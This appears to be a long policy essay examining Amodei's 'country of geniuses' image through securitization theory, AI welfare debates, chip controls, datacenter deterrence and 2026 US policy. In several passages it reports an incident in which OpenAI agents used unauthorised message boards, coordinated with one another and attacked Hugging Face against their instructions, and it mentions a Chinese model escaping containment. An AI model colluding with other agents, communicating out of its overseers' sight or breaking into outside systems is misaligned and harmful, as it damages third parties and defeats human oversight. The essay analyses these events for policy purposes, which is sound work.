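The investigators had far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. One researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. If that explains their behaviour, the solidarity was partly a skill that OpenAI had taught them, which they then used in a situation where it was unwanted. Even so, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

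### A country with a builder

Amodei asks the adviser to suppose that the country will "materialize somewhere in the world". In this scenario, nobody builds the country or could have decided not to. Real AI systems are built by companies that raise money, buy chips, sign electricity contracts and choose to start training runs, all under some government's laws. A state can't normally prevent a foreign country from existing, but it can inspect a company on its own territory, sue it, require it to get a licence or shut it down. The company can also decide not to build the system.

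A commenter on Amodei's essay at the online forum LessWrong made a similar point about the country's size. The commenter argued that humanity might just overcome fifty million geniuses thinking ten times as fast as people, but would have no hope against trillions of even cleverer minds, and asked why we should confront the problem at exactly the size of a country rather than before it threatens civilisation. The builder also makes most of its decisions in that earlier period, which is left out when the country is imagined as simply appearing.

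In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to make several decisions about running its agents that no government has to make about a foreign country. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage on an internal system. OpenAI paused a number of tests, dealt with the weakness it had found, wiped the old messages and approved a restart on 7 July. The main attack on Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block GPT-5.6 Sol from hacking, because it wanted to test hacking. The agents attacked Hugging Face against their instructions, but OpenAI had launched them by the tens of thousands, given many of them impossible tasks and let some run for days.

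It is harder to say how much blame OpenAI deserves, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether its safeguards were adequate or how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. A company can look up, at least in part, how its model came to behave as it does, while an adviser assessing a foreign power can only guess how its people came to be as they are.

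Amodei answers the charge that his picture hides the companies building AI by ranking them among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large datacenters. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the chief executive of an AI company to say. The companies own the datacenters, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He thinks ordinary corporate governance is probably inadequate, and asks for a lot of scrutiny. He also suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda.

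This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he sees danger only abroad. But it is mostly about a company misusing the geniuses, and an honest company is just as responsible for creating them. Hagens found it extraordinary that the head of a company would warn the public about his own product, and compared it to Philip Morris announcing a new cigarette that might cause cancer. Anyone who heard that would ask why the company was going ahead.

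Amodei answers, in TheZvi's summary, that others will go ahead regardless. If he is right, a single company that stopped would give up its influence and prevent very little. The argument is much weaker against a law that binds every company in a country, because domestic competitors would have to stop too. Foreign competitors would not, so the argument would then depend on what rival states do. A builder can still choose when to launch a model, how many copies to run and what access to give them, even if it can't stop everyone else from building one.

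The "country" is foreign to most of the world. An adviser in Nairobi or Brasília can't license a datacenter in Texas or find out what a company there is training. For them, the image of a powerful population appearing abroad without their consent is fairly accurate. It is least accurate for the United States, which has the most authority over the companies and whose policymakers Amodei was mainly trying to alert.

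### People or property?

The adviser is supposed to imagine 50 million "people" and wonder what they want, but a chapter later customers rent them. Anthropic's constitution also encourages Claude to think of itself as "a particular type of person". If a government discovered a human country of 50 million whose inhabitants worked without pay, could not leave, and could be switched off by their owner at any time, somebody in that government would raise their treatment as well as the balance of power. Yet all five of the adviser's worries concern what the geniuses might do to us.

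Some writers on AI welfare and rights think this treatment is a serious wrong, or soon could be. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* calls the present legal status of AIs, which people own and control, functionally equivalent to slavery. It argues for gradual legal reform that would give AIs with the agency and intelligence of human adults more than protection from suffering. *Factory farming intelligent minds* applies the language of slavery to today's models and says their experiences probably matter morally, though it calls this uncertain. On that view, the wrong starts with the decision to mass-produce them, long before they match a Nobel Prize winner.

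The comparison with slavery may fail because developers can shape an AI's drives. *Robert Long on how we're not ready for AI consciousness* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview with the founder of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems, discusses this difference. A human slave has aims that conflict with the owner's, but an AI might truly want to do the work it is given, and the inner conflict of servitude might never arise. People may still find it disturbing to design a contented servant. The moral and security worries are closely connected, because a genius that wants to help is neither resentful nor dangerous to its owner, while one whose training has failed may be both, if it can feel anything at all.

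Even people who want to treat AIs fairly would have trouble applying human rules to beings that a company can copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting them naively could be a disaster for humanity. A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status* asks, for example, how anyone would allot votes to copies. If each of the 50 million geniuses had a vote, a company that doubled its chips could add 50 million voters, all with opinions formed by the company's training.

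It isn't clear whether the individual is the copy or the model. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader asked for the name of the agent that had refused to attack Hugging Face, so that people could honour and remember it. That agent was very likely a copy of the same model as most of the attackers. If it behaved better only because it saw different messages in a different order, it is hard to say what deserves the honour.

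Others think the whole discussion is a mistake. Eleos works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences, wellbeing and consciousness. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* compares this to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. A model learns to predict text, and its developers then train it to give answers that suit a helpful assistant, so its account of its own feelings may only reflect that training. This is a strong objection to using interviews as evidence, but a model could have feelings even if its reports of them are unreliable.

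Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks users are the ones in danger of slavery. In *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026), he argues that ascribing human traits to chatbots gives power to the "techlords" who own them. "Our slavery will be one we have consented to, enthusiastically," he writes. He may be right about who profits from the habit, but that doesn't settle whether the machines have experiences.

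Someone who agrees with Varoufakis can still take the adviser's question seriously. The word "people" makes the threat easier to imagine, but a system needs no inner life to pursue a goal or break into a hospital's computers. Nobody had to decide whether the agents at OpenAI were conscious before locking them out.

Making the geniuses legal persons could matter a great deal for liability. A company might argue that they, not it, had carried out an attack, much as shareholders don't have to pay a limited company's debts. Supporters of AI rights could reply that an AI that owned property could at least pay some compensation. The law could let AIs own property and still make their builders pay the rest, but legislators would have to write that rule deliberately.

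## What calling AI a security threat does, and whether governments accepted it

A president who receives the adviser's report still has to believe it and then persuade others to accept measures they would normally refuse. Political scientists call this process securitization. The theory comes mainly from the 1998 book "Security: A New Framework for Analysis", by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Walt wanted to reserve "security" for military force, but Buzan and his co-authors thought that almost anything could become a security issue if somebody convinced enough people that survival depended on it.

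In their theory, such a claim involves a speaker, something whose survival is at stake (the "referent object"), a threat to it, and an audience that can accept or reject the claim. An audience that accepts it will tolerate exceptional measures, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights that people usually consider untouchable. Until an audience accepts the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

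The theory doesn't cover whether the danger is real. Governments have treated harmless minorities as mortal enemies and have ignored real epidemics. Amodei can therefore be trying to securitize AI and also be right that it is dangerous.

### The adviser's question as a security claim

Buzan and his co-authors thought that a speaker's position affects whether people accept a claim. Amodei runs a company, and few people would trust him on war as much as they might trust a senior official. His thought experiment partly avoids this problem because the line about the most serious threat in a century comes from an imagined report by a competent official.

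Amodei is less clear about whose survival is at stake. The adviser works for one "major state", but the essay opens with all of humanity entering a dangerous adolescence. If the United States needs protecting, a Chinese country of geniuses is the threat and an American one is the defence, but if humanity needs protecting, both are threats. The threat also changes as the adviser moves down the list, from the geniuses themselves to terrorists, dictators and companies.

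In Amodei's thought experiment, a head of state reads the report, but Amodei doesn't say how that person reacts. His real audience included the American policymakers he accused of dismissing the danger.

### A grave threat and a "surgical" response

Amodei describes an extreme threat but asks governments to intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple rules that impose the least burden necessary. He warns that saying no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake only provokes a backlash. His request is unusual for a security claim, because speakers normally describe a mortal danger to win acceptance for drastic measures.

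Amodei's own premises, though, provide a good reason for restraint. One of the adviser's worries is that somebody will use the geniuses to seize power, and a government with emergency powers over every AI company would be well placed to do so. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, repeat Wæver's warning that states may use securitization to expand their power without justification. They also mention that a badly frightened government might introduce mass surveillance to find people developing destructive technology. Amodei fears AI-powered surveillance too, so an emergency response could cause one of the dangers it was meant to prevent.

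Governments can make many useful AI rules without treating AI as an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers routinely report to regulators, and that AI companies could similarly report their training methods and test results. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before registering, monitoring and controlling every system above a certain capability. By that standard, the transparency rules that Amodei wanted in January were ordinary politics, although he used the language of emergency to get people's attention.

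He applied this restraint unevenly, however. The chip controls he exempted mainly affect China, while the rules for American companies, including his own, were light. He could fairly answer that a legislature can tighten a law later, but nobody can recall an exported chip. Even so, a reader could easily conclude from the essay that the grave threat comes from China.

Combining extreme language with modest requests is prudent policy but a risky way to persuade people, because an audience that accepts the threat can choose its own measures, which may be very different from the ones the speaker had in mind.

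### An enemy or a hazard

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the media. They coded passages by theme and found two kinds of security language in the government texts. Threat language names an adversary and justifies urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes conditions that might cause harm and leads to monitoring, precautions and safety margins.

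The researchers compare a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission's report refers to China 696 times. Militarization accounts for 10.7 percent of the codes they assigned to the report and 1.6 percent of those for the order, while regulation accounts for 3.3 percent in the report and 20.3 percent in the order. They attribute these differences mainly to the institutions' different jobs. They also consider whether the party in power matters, but find too little evidence to say.

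The technical organisations mostly wrote about a danger to all of humanity. Scholars call this macrosecuritization. For example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" was an exception, since he wanted to protect the "free world" from rivals such as China. Amodei's adviser uses threat language without naming the enemy, so a reader can take the threat to be one to all of humanity or one from a rival country.

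According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, fear for one's own nation can make everyone safer. If the US government forces its labs to guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. But a government that mainly fears losing a race may spend more, take less care and refuse agreements. In the extreme case, it might bomb a rival's datacenters before the rival finishes its AI. The researchers conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting cooperation than identifying threats. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is a judgement, because counting words can't show which approach works better.

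When Amodei presented his picture in 2026, much of Washington already saw AI as a security issue, with China as the threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Biden officials worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular in policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Combined with the existing rivalry, these ideas led to a strategy of stopping China from building AGI first by restricting its access to chips.

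Whether China is in this race is much less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that China's public statements and behaviour don't obviously suggest that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race comes "almost entirely" from people associated with the United States. China could still have this aim, since a secret programme wouldn't show up in its public behaviour. But the lack of public signs suggests that American officials settled the question of China's intentions, which the adviser was supposed to leave open, without much evidence.

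Treating AI as a security matter doesn't lead every government to the same policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that China treats threats from AI as challenges to social stability and national development. The result is comprehensive state regulation. In the United States, officials and companies have often cited national security as a reason for less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because it turns choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival.

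### Does the frame persuade voters?

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats are relatively easy to securitize, because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. This may be true of officials in a closed briefing, but the little evidence we have about voters suggests they are harder to persuade.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested directly whether describing AI as a national security threat changes people's opinions. The closest recent work is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking which of four messages would move them most and which least to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or write to a politician.

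Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mainly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last overall. But the test only ranked messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked ones might change some minds. None of the themes was national security as such. Trippenbach and his co-authors want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, but a message that doesn't move voters might still be the right one for a national security adviser.

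*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes an older experiment that tested arguments about an arms race with China. Zhang and Dafoe gave randomly chosen groups different messages, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. A warning about the risks of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, while the other messages had little effect. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it's a poor guide to what Americans would say now, but it shows that talking about danger between nations can make people less eager to compete.

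Recent polls also suggest that voters haven't fully accepted the race. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when forced to choose in April, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

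After the attack on Hugging Face, people who wanted stricter rules had a real event to point to. The research firm Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the firm held in July and August with conservative and liberal men and women. The message that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then described the attack, and only then turned to future catastrophe. In January, Amodei had used nearly the reverse order, introducing the catastrophe first and then looking for evidence in today's models. Focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is.

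### What security specialists worry about

In February 2025, nearly a year before Amodei's essay, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a similar list for RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. Their paper, "Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems", presents AGI as a plausible development that governments should prepare for, but does not predict when it will arrive.

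| RAND's problem | Amodei's closest worry |
|---|---|
| A "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives one side a decisive advantage | Misuse for seizing power |
| A broader shift in what makes nations powerful | Misuse for seizing power, economic disruption |
| Non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction | Misuse for destruction |
| Artificial entities with agency of their own | The country's own intentions |
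| Instability on the way to AGI and after it arrives | No close match |

The lists overlap a lot, so Amodei and AI companies are not alone in having the adviser's worries. The main difference is that Amodei's adviser considers one newcomer, while RAND also considers the instability that could result from existing states reacting to each other. If several governments each receive a report about the worst threat in a century, each has a reason to act before the others, even if no country of geniuses ever appears. These reports could make all of the governments less safe, even if each report is accurate.

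*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 security practitioners, most of whom serve or have served in the US government. More than 93 percent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they aren't typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, supported the survey. It ran from 30 April to 15 July, before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

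When officials ranked the top threats from advanced AI, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, 51 percent included automated disinformation, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. They thus mostly thought of AI as something an enemy uses. Yet their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher. Their estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent.

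Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents also thought no institution had a way to act on a sign that people were losing control of AI. Many people who write threat assessments apparently agree with Amodei's adviser about the size of the danger but have little confidence that a government would act on the report.

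The respondents also urged policymakers to treat AI as a "strategic environment" rather than merely a tool to acquire. This differs from picturing AI as either a foreign country or a weapon. An environment has no intentions to discover, and it changes what every state can do, including the adviser's own.

### What governments did in 2026

The first official reactions to the attack on Hugging Face were the kind that follow many corporate accidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and that a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. The incident clearly explains both requests, and officials could justify them without picturing AI as a "country of geniuses."

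President Trump was not persuaded that AI needed binding limits. Axios headlined its September report "Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs". He had already described the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI, according to Pew Research Center. Rivalry with China and the economic promise of AI explain this position better than the "country of geniuses" image or the incident, since both of those would have supported more caution.

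On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

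The summer's incidents are the most likely reason for the reporting channel. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Wired report from August that one of China's most powerful models had also escaped containment, so both governments now had the same problem at home. The channel would help if a swarm of agents got loose and one government wrongly suspected the other of an attack, but it would do little about a dictator who meant to use the geniuses.

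Four days later, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Amodei among the executives at the meeting, along with Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Meta, Google and Nvidia. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding and praised self-regulation.

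The incident probably explains what the accord covers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce controls by the end of the year so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording almost describes what happened at Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

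Commercial rivalry better explains why the accord is voluntary. A company that tightens its controls alone may lose time to competitors, so a promise six companies make together is easier to keep. A voluntary agreement can also weaken the case for a law. Neither motive is proven, and the administration had its own reasons for avoiding binding rules.

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers had used the word for decades, often when writing about a machine that people might not be able to control. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) instead announced that the president was inaugurating "the Era of Super Intelligence". The new name makes AI sound as powerful as Amodei's country of geniuses without suggesting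 that it is dangerous. Trump reportedly chose it because he disliked the word AI.

In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Its members would include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Of the events of 2026, this looks most like Amodei's thought experiment, because an intelligence chief is roughly the official he had in mind. But according to iDNES.cz, the force's task is to coordinate federal work so that America continues to lead the world in super intelligence, whereas an adviser in Amodei's story would have first asked whether it was safe.

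Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to the adviser's language in November, before travelling to China for another meeting between Trump and Xi. UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that he wanted the dialogue to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to maintain human control over the technology. He also said the countries would keep competing. Bessent was now treating loss of control as a danger to both countries, even though Trump rejected warnings about it.

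The American government thus accepted that AI matters enormously for national power, but it had largely believed this before 2026. By early December it had not accepted that AI itself was a threat requiring exceptional measures at home. The accord is less demanding for the companies than the rules aircraft makers follow in normal times, and at the December meeting officials said that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The image may have influenced individual officials, but the timing of these decisions and the emphasis on unexpected access and incident reports suggest that the events of the summer had much more influence.

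### Who gains from the alarm?

Critics suspect that AI companies describe their products as world-changing because it makes the companies look valuable. The phrase "country of geniuses" is particularly open to this charge, since investors can take it to mean that the product will do the work of millions of experts, and officials can take it to mean that the company is too important to lose.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* includes Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations among the industry filings that used national security language. Anthropic asked for measures that would require effort from AI companies, such as security testing, as well as measures that would help them, such as more electricity. A government that accepted the security argument could provide the electricity without adopting the testing.

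Amodei replies in the January essay that Anthropic has supported sensible regulation and export controls even when they went against government policy. He says many people warned him this could bring unfavourable treatment, but that Anthropic's valuation grew more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out.

Anthropic's valuation has grown, so its positions didn't ruin the company, but they are also weaker evidence of sacrifice. Its support for export controls is especially weak evidence, because the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Its support for domestic rules is somewhat better evidence, since those bind Anthropic too, although a large company with its own safety researchers can meet them more easily than a small one. The training delay that Amodei disclosed in November and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models are harder to explain as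 salesmanship.

RAND, which doesn't sell AI models, described many of the same dangers as Amodei. So did the practitioners in the 2026 survey, most of whom had spent part of their careers in government. Amodei's commercial interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the parts of his picture that are mostly his own, such as the arrival of 50 million geniuses around 2027, than to doubt the dangers that others also describe. The practitioners were more cautious about this forecast, with 63 percent expecting AGI-like systems by 2032.

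## Which remedies the picture supports: chip controls, armed democracies, state control or a slower pace

How a government should respond to the country of geniuses depends on who, if anyone, would control it. If a rival state might build it, the government can keep the necessary chips from that state or threaten to destroy its datacenters. If a domestic company has built it, the government can take control of the company. If nobody would be able to control it, the safest course is to delay it.

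Some of these policies conflict. If a government takes over its AI labs because it is afraid of them, it will look to other countries as if it is preparing to dominate them. Hiding datacenters from foreign spies also makes it harder for anyone to check whether a government is keeping a promise to slow down.

### Keeping the country out of a rival's hands

A country of geniuses needs an enormous number of advanced chips. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States or friendly places, can design the best chips or build the machines that make them, so governments can influence who gets a country of geniuses by deciding who gets the chips. In January 2026 Amodei again argued for strict export controls, and compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He thought China was several years from making enough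 advanced chips of its own and that the geniuses would probably arrive before then, so the controls wouldn't have to hold for long.

Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, distinguishes controls on chip-making equipment, which hardly anyone in Washington disputes, from controls on the chips themselves, which Trump has loosened considerably. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wants to sell more chips to China. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, points out that Huang never accepted the idea of a decisive race and has said he doesn't think it matters who gets there first. Huang's position is at least consistent, because someone who doesn't expect a country of geniuses has little reason to fear selling China the chips to build one.

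David Sacks, who co-wrote the White House's AI policy, warns that the United States would stop being the world's leading country if it lost the AI race, yet he would let Nvidia sell China everything but its latest chips. Supporters usually say such sales keep China dependent on American technology. That might work with an ordinary product, but if China used the chips to run 50 million geniuses, it would surely have some of them design its own chips.

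How much the controls achieve is less clear. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the best Chinese models are only six and a half months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* attributes much of this to the advantage of following, like that of a cyclist who meets less wind behind the leader. Chinese labs can train on the answers of American models (a technique called distillation), copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. The article estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without a leader to follow. By these estimates, following saves them about seven months, roughly as long as the current gap, and chip controls alone can't remove that advantage. Amodei also wants a crackdown on distillation and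 better security at the labs.

Tighter controls on chip-making equipment might have a larger effect, but they would work slowly. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection by Saif Khan's think tank, the Center for Technology and Statecraft, that if exports of this equipment stopped now, China might produce roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. By Amodei's forecast, the country of geniuses would have existed for years by then. Equipment controls therefore make more sense for people who expect it to arrive late, but their strongest supporters tend to expect it soon.

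Amodei wants to deny China the chips, and he also wants democracies to arm themselves with AI. In January he proposed that they use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He thought fully autonomous weapons had legitimate uses, but feared that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, and a drone army might remove that check.

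He doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a rival's geniuses, so he thinks even nuclear-armed democracies need AI weapons. But Chinese and Russian officials can reason the same way about American geniuses. If a democracy builds AI weapons to protect itself, other nuclear powers may conclude that their own nuclear weapons will soon stop protecting them.

Max Tegmark objects to the entente strategy that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. This objection applies more to the arms build-up than to the chip controls. Tegmark also thinks that recognizing the danger could end the race. A government that understood it would lose control of AGI would stop its own companies out of self-interest, much as it stops them from releasing dangerous drugs, and wouldn't have to trust the other side's good intentions. Once two great powers had done this, both would want to stop everyone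 else.

Whether a government should race anyway depends on how it compares two bad outcomes. Suppose that one country building alone has a 20 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and that two countries hurrying to beat each other raise the chance to 40 percent. Call the harm from losing control C, and the harm from a rival's victory with AI that it does control D. A government that stays out while its rival builds faces an expected harm of

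0.2C + 0.8D.

If it races and has an even chance of winning, it faces

0.4C + 0.3D.

Racing looks better whenever extinction (C) is less than 2.5 times as bad as a rival's victory (D). A government that considers the two equally bad will race even though this doubles the risk of extinction, while one that considers extinction three times as bad will not race.

The probabilities are invented, but officials do talk as if D were enormous. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Bessent saying of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter". The column compares these remarks with a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for any agreement. Amodei's image raises D by suggesting that the country of geniuses might dominate the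 world, but it also raises C by suggesting that the country might be disloyal. Readers of the same essay can therefore reach opposite conclusions about racing.

Amodei would dispute the size of the risk. In November he wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or why he expects to notice if it stops being true. TheZvi supports three bills in Congress that would tighten the chip controls, but he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that the United States would have ways to manage a Chinese victory if that were the only worry. On this view, treating AI mainly as a contest between adversaries puts a manageable problem ahead of building AI safely, which nobody knows how to do.

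### Threatening to break the datacenter

Export controls come too late for a rival that already has the chips. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other instead. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

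Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that expecting this should deter every state from trying. The sabotage could start with spying and escalate to covertly corrupting a training run, openly attacking the computers or their power supply, and, as a last resort, bombing the datacenter. They thought states were already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are vulnerable and hard to hide. They wanted governments to make deterrence more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building datacenters far from cities, and allowing inspections. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they expected China to notice and try to stop.

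The adviser's question leads naturally to a policy of preventive attack. If the country would be dangerous whatever its goals, and might think ten times as fast as everyone else, the best time to act is before it exists. An attack is also easier to justify because the target is a datacenter. Destroying a nation of 50 million people because it might become dangerous would be an atrocity, but a well-timed attack on a cooling system in the desert might kill nobody.

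Critics quickly attacked the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM it has to strike first, based on what its spies think a datacenter is doing. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that states could reliably detect the decisive moment, or destroy a project spread over many sites. They also feared that an attack on another power's territory would start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposed red line was too vague and that states would have to draw it earlier in AI development.

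As The New Indian Express notes, a datacenter training an AI's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes from the outside. Suppose that one in twenty large training runs is a real attempt at dominance, and that a spy agency correctly identifies 90 percent of those but also raises the alarm over 10 percent of the harmless ones. About two out of three alarms will then be false. A government could demand stronger evidence and miss more of the real attempts, or it could attack many harmless datacenters, whose owners may retaliate.

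Deterrence doesn't require certainty, and supporters can fairly reply that a lab might hesitate to spend a hundred billion dollars on a project with even a moderate chance of ending in sabotage. But sabotage mostly just delays a project. If a lab is six months ahead and an attack sets it back three, it is still three months ahead, so the saboteur has to succeed repeatedly against a lab that is getting better at defending itself.

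Chip controls also make this kind of deterrence lopsided, because it depends on both sides having something valuable to lose. If the United States had 16 times China's computing power, China would have far more datacenters to sabotage than the United States would. A state that can't buy chips also has more reason to destroy its rival's. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted chip controls as well, mainly to keep AI from terrorists, but stricter controls on China would probably make the deterrence less stable.

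### When the country belongs to a company

A government that fears another state's geniuses would find it hard to ignore a company at home that owns some. Leicht's *Locked Down* compares such companies to the warlords and aristocrats whom early nation states disarmed.

States later absorbed tanks, missiles and supercomputers in the same way, and Leicht expects them to do it again with AI. He calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the security risks are real and that the state will step in whatever anyone says, but he fears frontier AI will end up with the intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees.

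Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how this can begin. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the history from an appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and the "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department that its AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept.

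Amodei refused on the 26th. In a public statement, he said that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could build a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government is allowed to buy. He also pointed out that two of the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic contradicted each other. One was to label the company a security risk, and the other was to use the Defense Production Act to make it cooperate because its model was essential to security.

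On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation in March. DW reports that she thought the government was free not to use Anthropic's products, but seemed to be punishing the company for publicly criticising it. She ruled for Anthropic again in August. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a security system. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law in that case covers sabotage or unwanted changes by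 "any person", and the majority decided that the person didn't have to be hostile.

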